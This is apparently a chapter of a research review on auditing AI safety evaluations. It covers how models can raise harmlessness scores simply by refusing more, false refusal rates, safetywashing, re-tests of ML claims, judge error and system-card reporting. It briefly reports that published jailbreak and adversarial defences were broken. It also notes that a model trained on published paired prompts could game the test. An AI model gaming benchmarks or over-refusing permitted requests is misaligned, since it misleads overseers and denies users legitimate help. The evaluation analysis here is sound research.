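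Guard classifiers are a more promising start because one paper can report results at several cut-offs. *Modelling multiple thresholds in meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Steinhauser, Schumacher and Rücker, 2016) describes a method that uses all the cut-offs each study reports to estimate how scores are distributed among sick and healthy people. Applied to several papers on the same guard, the method would estimate the hit rate and false refusal rate at any cut-off.

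It would also avoid choosing one cut-off per paper, which tends to make a test look better than it is because studies often report the cut-off that worked best on their own data. In *Comparison of Different Methods for the Meta‐Analysis of Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies*, Stoye, Raths and colleagues (2026) compared 11 methods in 384 simulated settings and found that those using several cut-offs had about the same bias as those using one. Their main advantage was estimating both error rates at each cut-off, which a developer needs when choosing the cut-off for a guard.

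## Replication and re-testing in machine learning

Repeating a safety test with the same model, prompts and judge will not expose a threshold effect. A model that refuses more of everything will do so again, and its higher score will appear to replicate. A re-test can expose the effect only if it holds equal a condition that the original comparison let vary. Machine-learning researchers have run such re-tests for years, mostly outside safety, and many of the claimed gains shrank or disappeared.

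### Older gains re-tested under equal conditions

The classic re-tests date from 2017 to 2020 and are history rather than evidence about current systems. They mostly equalised tuning effort, because researchers often tune their own method carefully and compare it with older methods that nobody has tuned for the task.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven versions of the generative adversarial network, an image generator in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. All seven used the same network design, with one partial exception. The researchers tried 100 random combinations of training settings for each version on each of four image sets. They concluded that no version consistently beat one from the original 2014 paper. They also found that a poor method could beat a good one if they tried many settings for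 the poor method and few for the good one.

One newer method did better in their results than that conclusion suggests, so equal tuning removed the clear ranking but not every difference between methods. The Wasserstein GAN had a better average score than the 2014 version on all four image sets, narrowly on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8, where lower is better) and clearly on faces (41.3 against 55.0). A refinement of it had the best score of all on faces (30.0) but did far worse than either on digits (20.3).

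Replication results were worse for recommender systems, which suggest films or products. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce the results of 18 conference papers that proposed neural methods, and succeeded with only 7. They ran those seven methods with the original data and settings, and used the same evaluation code to test several simple methods, each tuned by trying 35 settings. Six of the neural methods often performed worse than a simple method. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

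One of these comparisons is similar to the example of the program that refuses everything. On data from a consumer review site, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The original paper did not include this baseline.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and its papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reported that one widely cited paper had used a stronger network than its rivals. Before any training on the task, that network already found a matching bird photograph 49% of the time, compared with 41% for the rivals' network. Most papers had also chosen their settings using the test results. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the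 same network, image processing and batch size, and tuned the settings without the test data, most methods performed about equally well.

The closest parallel to a threshold effect is in pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Removing more usually lowers accuracy, so each method has a trade-off curve much like an ROC curve. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers and found that most reported no more than three points on each curve, and often only one. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and the most common pairing of network and dataset appeared in only 22 papers. Pruning clearly works, but Blalock and colleagues could not determine which method was best, so it is unknown how many of the claimed improvements over other methods were real.

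### Defences that nobody had attacked properly

Re-tests of defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, found the highest failure rates. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner completely broke six of the nine defences they examined and partly broke another. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 they tried. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

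When a developer lowers a model's threshold, the reported hit rate is correct but the increase in false refusals is missing. Weak testing makes the hit rate itself wrong, because nobody tried the attacks that work. Suppose a defence cuts attack success from 60% to 5% and leaves false refusals at 2%. Adjusting for false refusals would not reduce the gain. If an attacker who understands the defence then succeeds 90% of the time, the gain was not real, and recalculating the original figures could not have shown this. The attention-monitoring defence TERM has not yet been tested against such an attacker.

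### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) define the term as presenting such general gains as progress in safety, and they measure how susceptible each safety benchmark is to it.

They began by giving each model a capabilities score. They collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of the 12 results along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled result on test j, and wⱼ is the weight of that test, then

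capabilities score of model i = Σⱼ wⱼBᵢⱼ

This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between this number and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the benchmark ranks the models exactly as general capability does.

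| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that a judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
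| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table correlate with general capability at least as strongly as those tests do with each other. About half of all the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Adversarial wording did not always lower the correlation. AdvGLUE, a set of language questions altered to mislead models, had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered questions.

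The choice of metric can decide the result. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had only 0.20. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the Brier score is a sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − confidence)² + average of p(1 − p)

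Here p is the chance of being right at each level of confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0 + 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better (lower) score.

Ren and colleagues controlled for capability but not for how readily a model refuses, so a model may be able to score higher on a benchmark that passes their check just by refusing more often. The jailbreak tests passed, but if developers set refusal thresholds without regard to capability, the resulting score differences would not correlate with capability. Multiple-choice TruthfulQA has the reverse problem because its scores mostly follow capability, even though a model cannot raise them by abstaining when the standard form requires it to pick an answer.

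A single gain can also pass one check and fail the other. The invented model B's 15-point gain in hit rate over model A disappears after adjustment for false refusals, but it is not safetywashing if B knows and reasons no better than A. Model C's gain remains after the adjustment, but it may be a by-product of scale if C is simply a larger model than A. Users are safer with C either way, because the capability check only tests whether safety work deserves credit for the gain.

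With 26 models, the correlation of −0.31 for human-written jailbreaks has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.1, even if we treat models from the same family as independent. Differences between models are also weak evidence about the effect of a method applied to one model. If a training technique raises a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its other scores, capability does not explain the gain, even if the benchmark correlates closely with capability across models. Ren and colleagues discuss holding the model fixed as a safeguard, but argue that researchers tend to ignore such norms in follow-up work.

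Their boldest conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research, goes well beyond these data. Their correlations for "alignment" come from two tests of which replies people or judges prefer, which are a narrow proxy for the failures the theory is about.

### Newer models and less stable correlations

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Their results broadly support *Safetywashing*. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with rankings on other tests of the same concept, though some of the correlations with capability were negative. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new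 model, correlated more strongly with reasoning than with other measures of bias.

They also found, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had found, that models with higher scores for refusing harmful requests tended to score lower for answering benign ones. To test whether two benchmarks measure the same trait, they hid a fifth of the individual results and predicted them, first from a single ability for each model and then from a separate ability for each benchmark. Using separate abilities increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal, more than for any other pairing of concepts. The increase was 0.021 when both benchmarks tested refusal.

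This does not show that the two abilities are independent. In this type of model, a higher ability can only raise scores, so one ability cannot represent strictness, which raises refusal scores and lowers the others. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe behaviour scores before comparing them with capability. If they did not also reverse the over-refusal scores, a single strictness trait might explain much of the 0.062.

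Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to agree if both used a language model as judge than if both tested the same concept. This makes it more plausible that AdvBench and Health-ORSC formed a separate group in the earlier study partly because both use judges that search for set phrases.

Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation project. On ten shared benchmarks the average correlation was 0.74, but on four that required a free-form answer in an exact format it was only 0.25, probably because HELM had given the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so both averages are rough. Still, a change in prompting apparently reordered the models on an unchanged benchmark.

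The sign of the jailbreak correlation also seems to depend on the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared resistance to three jailbreak templates with scores on two knowledge tests. The correlation was 0.08 for 21 models released in 2024–25 and 0.34 for an expanded set of 41. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations with older models and other attacks.

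Wang's team was itself misled by a small sample. Among its first seven models, those that completed fewer harmful tasks also seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

### Hallucination detectors with a different answer key

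Another kind of re-test keeps the same systems but changes how researchers grade the answers. A hallucination detector scores each answer for how likely it is to be false. Researchers usually evaluate detectors by the area under the ROC curve, which requires first labelling each answer right or wrong. Many papers did this with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and labelled any answer scoring below 0.3 a hallucination.

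*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) kept the same answers and detectors but replaced the ROUGE labels with labels from GPT-4o mini. The next table gives the average area under the ROC curve over three sets of questions.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE → judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
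| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 |

All six detectors did worse under the judge than under ROUGE on Mistral, but three did better on Llama, so the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. Semantic entropy was the best detector on both models under the judge, whereas under ROUGE the best was effective rank on Llama and Eigenscore on Mistral.

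The paper's headline figure, a drop of 45.9%, also needs care because it is calculated as a share of the new value. It refers to perplexity on one set of questions, where the ROC area fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31.5% from the old value. Since guessing gives 0.5, the detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

Much of that advantage came from answer length. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE cutoff whether or not they were correct, so a detector that reacted to long answers appeared to detect falsehoods. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no new falsehood, raised the measured ROC area on one question set from 0.85 to 0.96.

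Answer length still helped detect wrong answers even under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With a few worked examples in Mistral's prompt, the average length of its sampled answers gave an ROC area of 0.71, better than four of the five detectors in that comparison.

The judge's labels are also an imperfect standard. In a check on 200 answers, human raters agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE, but the researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so the check exaggerates how often ROUGE errs on ordinary answers. The judge also labels refusals as hallucinations. A model that abstained more would therefore seem to hallucinate more, and a detector could improve its score just by flagging answers that contain "I don't know".

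### The nearest thing to an audit of safety papers

No published study appears to have re-scored the claims of a set of safety papers at equal false refusal rates or equal answer rates. Zhang and colleagues came close by comparing, at equal answer rates, three ways of training models to abstain, and the reanalysis of the fake-news games did the equivalent for psychology. For safety benchmarks, the nearest work is Wang and colleagues' audit of tests for AI agents, which shows how a headline metric can hide the threshold.

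One of those tests, R-Judge, asks a model whether stored records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its official score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, so the program's F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

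Wang and colleagues did not compare models at equal false alarm rates, but their published rates make this comparison possible. The table shows three of their models and the constant program, with most values calculated from those rates.

| | Unsafe records caught | Benign records flagged | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 14% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini | 55% | 3% | 0.70 | 2.0 |
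| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 96% | 0.70 | too uncertain |
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

o3-mini is far behind DeepSeek-V3 on F1 and level with a Llama model that flags almost everything, but its d′ is nearly equal to DeepSeek-V3's. Under the equal-variance formula, o3-mini would catch about 82% of unsafe records if it flagged 14% of benign ones, and DeepSeek-V3's 29-point lead would shrink to about 2 points.

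The verdict on safetywashing also depends on the metric. R-Judge looks like a capability test when judged by F1, but not when judged only by false alarms. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of benign records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

### Why such audits are rare

Papers often lack half of the data, as Wan and colleagues found for red teaming. Agent benchmarks have a similar gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 benchmarks as "safety-only".

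An auditor could fill the gap by running the systems again, if they were still available. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues requested any missing code or data and waited 30 days, but still could not reproduce 11 of 18 papers. Some of the published code was only a skeleton. With commercial language models, the provider can also change or retire the model behind a service. Wang and colleagues saved their logs, so anyone can repeat their calculations without contacting a provider, but they warn that nobody can fully pin down the services needed to regenerate the answers. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the models they test, adds that the number of possible configurations is growing faster than reporting practices can keep up.

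Re-testing also takes a lot of computing time. Lucic and colleagues estimated that repeating their experiments would take 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time, and Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on much faster processors. Shorter tests would help, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they could cut several safety benchmarks by 97–99%. But an auditor with saved outputs and labels for both harmful and benign prompts could recalculate the results with little more than a spreadsheet, so computing time explains the lack of re-runs better than it explains the lack of recalculations.

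There is less evidence on incentives. Ren and colleagues argue, without measurements, that companies want good publicity and researchers want safety grants, so both have a reason to present any gain as a safety gain. The pruning review offers some indirect evidence of neglect, since it found dozens of modern methods that no later paper had used for comparison. Re-tests can still be published, and conferences accepted both the pruning review and the first study of recommender systems. An audit does not require a large laboratory either, as all five members of Wang's team describe themselves as independent researchers. Developers can improve their harmlessness figures by lowering the threshold for refusal, but this annoys paying customers, so they also have a reason to measure false refusals and perhaps to publish the rates.

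Existing reproducibility programmes can identify results that nobody else can obtain, but not threshold effects, which reproduce reliably. One such programme began in 2019, when NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a policy on sharing code, a checklist for authors and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers.

Shared records of individual answers are more useful for this purpose. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on AI evaluation, has started to collect them from the research community. Desai and colleagues have released theirs for all 53 models, including results on both refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Where the release covers two successive models from one developer, an auditor could compare their operating points without running either model. The release would not help with claims about training methods or jailbreak defences. Testing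 those claims requires results for the same model with and without the method or defence.

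## What papers and system cards must report for an audit

Several reanalyses of published gains are inconclusive because a developer left out one number. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra had no benign requests, Anthropic's chart for Claude 2.1 had no numerical values, and the comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 depended on an assumed slope. Anyone who has run a safety test already has most of what an auditor needs, so meeting the minimum requirements below is more a matter of reporting than of running new experiments.

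| What to publish | What an outsider can't work out without it |
|---|---|
| Counts of each outcome, for harmful and benign prompts | The false refusal rate, and so d′, c and the hit rate at a matched false refusal rate |
| The same counts for the old system, rerun under the same settings | Whether the model changed or only the test did |
| Correct, wrong and abstained counts | The answer rate and the random-withholding baseline |
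| The outcome for each prompt | Paired margins of error, and results on subsets of prompts |
| Results at a second threshold, or a confidence score for every item | The slope of the ROC curve, or the risk-coverage curve |
| The judge, its cutoff and both of its error rates | The true rate of harmful replies |
| Intervals, with the number of runs | Whether a gain exceeds chance |
| The rule for coding partial help | What the hit rate and false refusal rate mean |

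The old system needs to be run again because a score copied from an earlier report may come from a different test. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older cards. The software that runs a test can also change the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an old open model with two published scores on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, that differed because of the evaluation software.

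For factual questions, it is enough to report two of the three shares (right, wrong and abstained), provided readers know what they are shares of. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1-mini hallucinated less often than GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA. GPT-4o mini was right on 9% of questions and wrong on 90%, while o1-mini was right on 7% and wrong on 60%. The remaining 33% for o1-mini are presumably abstentions. If GPT-4o mini had withheld answers at random until it answered as rarely as o1-mini, it would have been right on 6% and wrong on 61%. Nearly all of the 30-point fall could therefore be a threshold effect. However, the card also describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers". If the 9% and 7% are shares of attempted answers, o1-mini was less accurate than GPT-4o mini when it did answer. A column for the share of abstentions would have shown which reading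 is correct.

### A filled-in example

The next table gives invented results for a model upgrade. Each version received the same 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 benign prompts on similar subjects and 1,000 factual questions. The developer also ran the old version with a stricter system prompt.

| | Old version | Old version, stricter | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: refused | 780 | 850 | 820 |
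| Harmful: safe partial help | 60 | 55 | 90 |
| Harmful: harmful help | 160 | 95 | 90 |
| Benign: answered in full | 930 | 880 | 860 |
| Benign: answered in part | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Benign: refused | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Factual: correct | 520 | not run | 500 |
| Factual: wrong | 380 | not run | 280 |
| Factual: abstained | 100 | not run | 220 |
| Harmful replies the judge caught, in a human check | 45 of 50 | not checked | 45 of 50 |
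| Harmless replies the judge flagged, in a human check | 3 of 100 | not checked | 3 of 100 |

The share of harmful prompts that got a harmless reply rose from 84% to 91%. If only outright refusals of benign prompts count as errors, the false refusal rate rose from 4% to 5%. The equal-variance formula predicts that the old version would have reached 86.4% at a 5% false refusal rate, so about 4.6 of the 7 points remain after adjusting for the change in false refusals. As a check using the stricter run, a straight line on the z-score scale between the old version's two settings gives 86.2%, so the assumption of equal variances hardly matters here.

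Whether there is any gain depends on the rule for partial answers. If a partial answer to a benign prompt counts as a refusal, the false refusal rates become 7% and 14%. The old version would then have reached an estimated 91.8%, slightly more than the new one.

Under the first rule, d′ rises by 0.24, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.24 if the analyst treats the two runs as independent, so the rise could just about be chance. Suppose the item-level data show that both versions gave harmless replies to the same 820 harmful prompts and refused the same 30 benign ones. Accounting for this overlap narrows the margin to ±0.15 without the developer having to rerun anything.

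On the factual questions, wrong answers fell from 380 to 280, but the answer rate also fell from 90% to 78%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left about 329 wrong answers, so roughly half of the improvement remains after accounting for the lower answer rate.

The last two rows allow a correction for the judge's mistakes. If s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

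true harmful share = (measured harmful share − f)/(s − f)

With s at 90% and f at 3%, the measured 16% and 9% become 14.9% and 6.9%, so the real improvement is 8 points instead of 7. But if the new version's harmful replies were subtler and the judge caught only 60% of them, its true rate would be 10.5% and the improvement only 4.4 points. Developers should therefore check the judge on replies from both versions. A single figure for agreement with human raters is not enough, because it combines s and f.

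### When a weaker model answers

The sample table assumes that the model under test writes every reply. That was not true of Claude Fable 5, whose guard classifiers could route a flagged request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble this caused independent testers.

In Anthropic's own apps the switch happened automatically, and Claude Code, its programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Through the API, a flagged request produced a refusal unless the tester had turned on the fallback. Testers therefore had to decide whose answers they were scoring, and they chose differently:

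| Tester | Treatment of flagged requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Blended Opus 4.8's answers into the score | First place on its index, with 64.9 |
| Vals AI, science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Accepted Opus 4.8's answers | 93.18%, second place |
| Vals AI, same questions | Counted refusals as failures | 55.56%, 94th place |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% alone, 17.6% on diverted tasks, 22.0% combined |

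The two Vals AI scores imply that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5 on the science questions. But the same scoring choice moved the overall Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over many tests can hide the problem almost completely.

A separate score for the tasks that Fable 5 did alone gives the clearest view of the model itself, but only if its rivals are scored on the same tasks, since the flagged ones may be harder or easier. Agents' Last Exam reports this comparison, and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone. The published figures still aren't quite consistent. The article says about 35% of tasks were refused, which would give a combined score of 21.0%, but the reported 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15%. The two shares must count different things, and publishing the number of tasks in each group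 would show what each one counts.

These were capability tests, but the same choice affects a safety audit. Suppose a guard diverts 8 of 100 benign requests to the weaker model, which answers 7 of them. The false refusal rate is 1% if an answer from either model counts as an answer, and 8% if every diversion counts as a refusal. For a system that stops 95% of harmful requests under either rule, d′ is 3.97 under the first rule and 3.05 under the second. Dropping the diverted requests from the analysis would be worse still, because the only harmful requests left would be those the guard missed.

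A system card should list requests diverted to a weaker model as a separate outcome and score that model's replies separately. It should also give the date of the test, because a developer can retune the classifiers at any time without renaming the model.

### What existing standards ask for

Medical reporting standards have called for both error rates for years. The 2015 version of STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, calls for a table of test results against patients' true condition, which gives all four counts. It also includes the cut-off and the reason for choosing it, confidence intervals, and an explanation of how the researchers handled indeterminate results. The last item is the closest medical equivalent of a rule for partial help.

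Proposals for AI each cover other parts of the list. REFORMS, a checklist for research that uses machine learning, deals with general faults such as test data leaking into training. Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors and question-by-question comparisons between models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2023 that researchers should publish the result for every test item. None of this advice requires researchers who test a model on harmful prompts to report results on benign ones too.

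The closest standard for system cards is the *STREAM (ChemBio)* checklist (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025). Under it, developers should report the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If a model was the judge, they should also say whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automatic ones. But the checklist covers tests for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge and has no item on false refusals. It also doesn't call for the judge's two error rates.

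Government guidance has also concentrated on capability. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft on automated benchmarks in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices, one part of which covers analysing and reporting results. In a separate publication on statistics, NIST uses 22 models and three capability benchmarks to demonstrate a way to calculate more precise intervals. Another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027.

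The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance in July 2026 that builds on the January draft. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells testers to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, and to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Both points are on the minimum list. However, the guidance explicitly excludes refusal tests, other safeguard tests and the interpretation of results.

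Shared file formats address a different problem, collecting the data in one place. *Every Eval Ever* defines a common record for evaluation results and had collected more than 200,000 by May 2026. A record can include confidence intervals and show whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. A companion file can store every prompt, reply and score. Batzner and colleagues made that file optional and required few fields so that old results would qualify. This is sensible for building a large collection, but it means that a record can be valid with only a refusal score for harmful prompts. A simple improvement would be a field linking that score to the refusal score for benign prompts.

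Published results usually lack even basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results, drawn largely from this collection. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Rerunning the old system may therefore give a different score from the published one.

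### How OpenAI's safety metrics changed

OpenAI's system cards show that a developer can publish both rates, stop, and start again.

| System card | Main measures of refusal behaviour |
|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | Two: *not_unsafe*, the share of replies that respect OpenAI's policy, and *not_overrefuse*, the share of benign requests answered |
| o3-mini | The same two |
| o3 and o4-mini | *not_unsafe*, with one combined over-refusal figure for the easier test |
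| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | *not_unsafe* alone |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Safe completion rate, plus a chart of safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests |

The o1 system card reports how often models answer benign requests for some refusal tests but not others. On the harder of two refusal tests, the safe share rose from 71.3% for GPT-4o to 92% for o1, but the card gives no corresponding rate for benign requests. It gives both rates for the image test, where GPT-4o was safe on 99% of disallowed requests but answered only 48% of benign ones, while o1 scored 96% on both.

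In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether o1 had made real progress or was just less paranoid, and how many benign requests it would answer if it were strict enough to be 99% safe again. OpenAI's two figures are enough to answer this. The equal-variance formula gives about 88%, or between 79% and 93% allowing for rounding. GPT-4o answered 48%, so most of the improvement remains. Even with a slope of 0.5, o1 would answer about 73%.

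OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* kept an over-refusal figure only for the standard test, on which recent models already did very well. By March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had no over-refusal score in its section on baseline safety tests. OpenAI explains there that it had moved to harder prompts because the older tests no longer separated its models. That justifies writing harder benign prompts as much as harder harmful ones. The same card does take the paired approach for monitors that read the model's reasoning, giving both their true positive and true negative rates.

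The chart in the Astra card supplies the missing rate. But when a release improves one rate and worsens the other, an auditor would want the exact values and the number of prompts, because values read off a chart are too imprecise for low error rates.

### Objections to disclosure

Published test prompts can end up in training data. A model trained on both halves of a paired test can learn to refuse one list and answer the other. Its d′ on that test would then rise without its judgement improving on other prompts, and reanalysis would not remove the false gain.

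This is a strong argument against publishing every prompt, but a developer can still release both models' outcomes on each prompt, identified by a number and a topic. That is enough to calculate paired margins of error. The developer can also publish half of the prompts and hold back the rest, so that a much higher score on the public half would be evidence that a model was trained on those prompts.

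Independent testers can hold items back too. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the private items to the developer's servers. Anthropic required Fable 5's users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on the model. Testers who hold items back therefore need the developer to agree not to retain them.

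Publishing jailbreaks and detailed harmful replies carries a serious risk of misuse. A list of which attacks worked on which models would be useful to attackers. The counts in the sample table would not be, and neither would a guard's error rates at several cutoffs, which show how often the guard fails but not which prompts get through. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and printing that body's statement in the system card. The same body could inspect the replies, check the judge and publish the corrected counts. Readers would have to trust it, but that is better than trusting the developer alone.

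Publishing counts adds little cost, because the developer has already produced them to calculate its percentages. Item-level records also need little extra work, since *Every Eval Ever* includes converters for the logs of three widely used testing programs. Rerunning the old model and trying a second threshold do cost money, but shorter tests can reduce the expense.

The adaptive tests built by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which need only about ten items for several safety benchmarks, pick each item according to the model's earlier answers, looking for the one with the most information:

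information = a²P(1 − P)

Among items that separate models equally sharply (the same a), an item gives about 25 times as much information when the model's chance of earning the point (P) is 50% as when it is 99%. Most prompts in a long benchmark therefore add little information, because the model is almost certain to refuse or to answer them.

An auditor would need one short test for harmful prompts and another for benign ones. A ten-item test can't directly measure a false refusal rate of 0.5%, so short tests would suit a second threshold setting or a quick check by an outsider better than the main result. An auditor can also compare an API's current answers with stored item-level answers to test whether the developer is still serving the model described in its system card.

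### What the law requires

The European Union has the most relevant rules. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The International Network notes that an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A regulator could reasonably argue that a refusal score without a false refusal rate lacks internal validity. But these general standards do not themselves require anyone to publish the four counts, and the reproducibility requirement would not rule out a threshold effect, which also appears when the evaluation is repeated.

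The White House said in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the government had disclosed neither the document nor its metrics. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether the tests include any benign requests.
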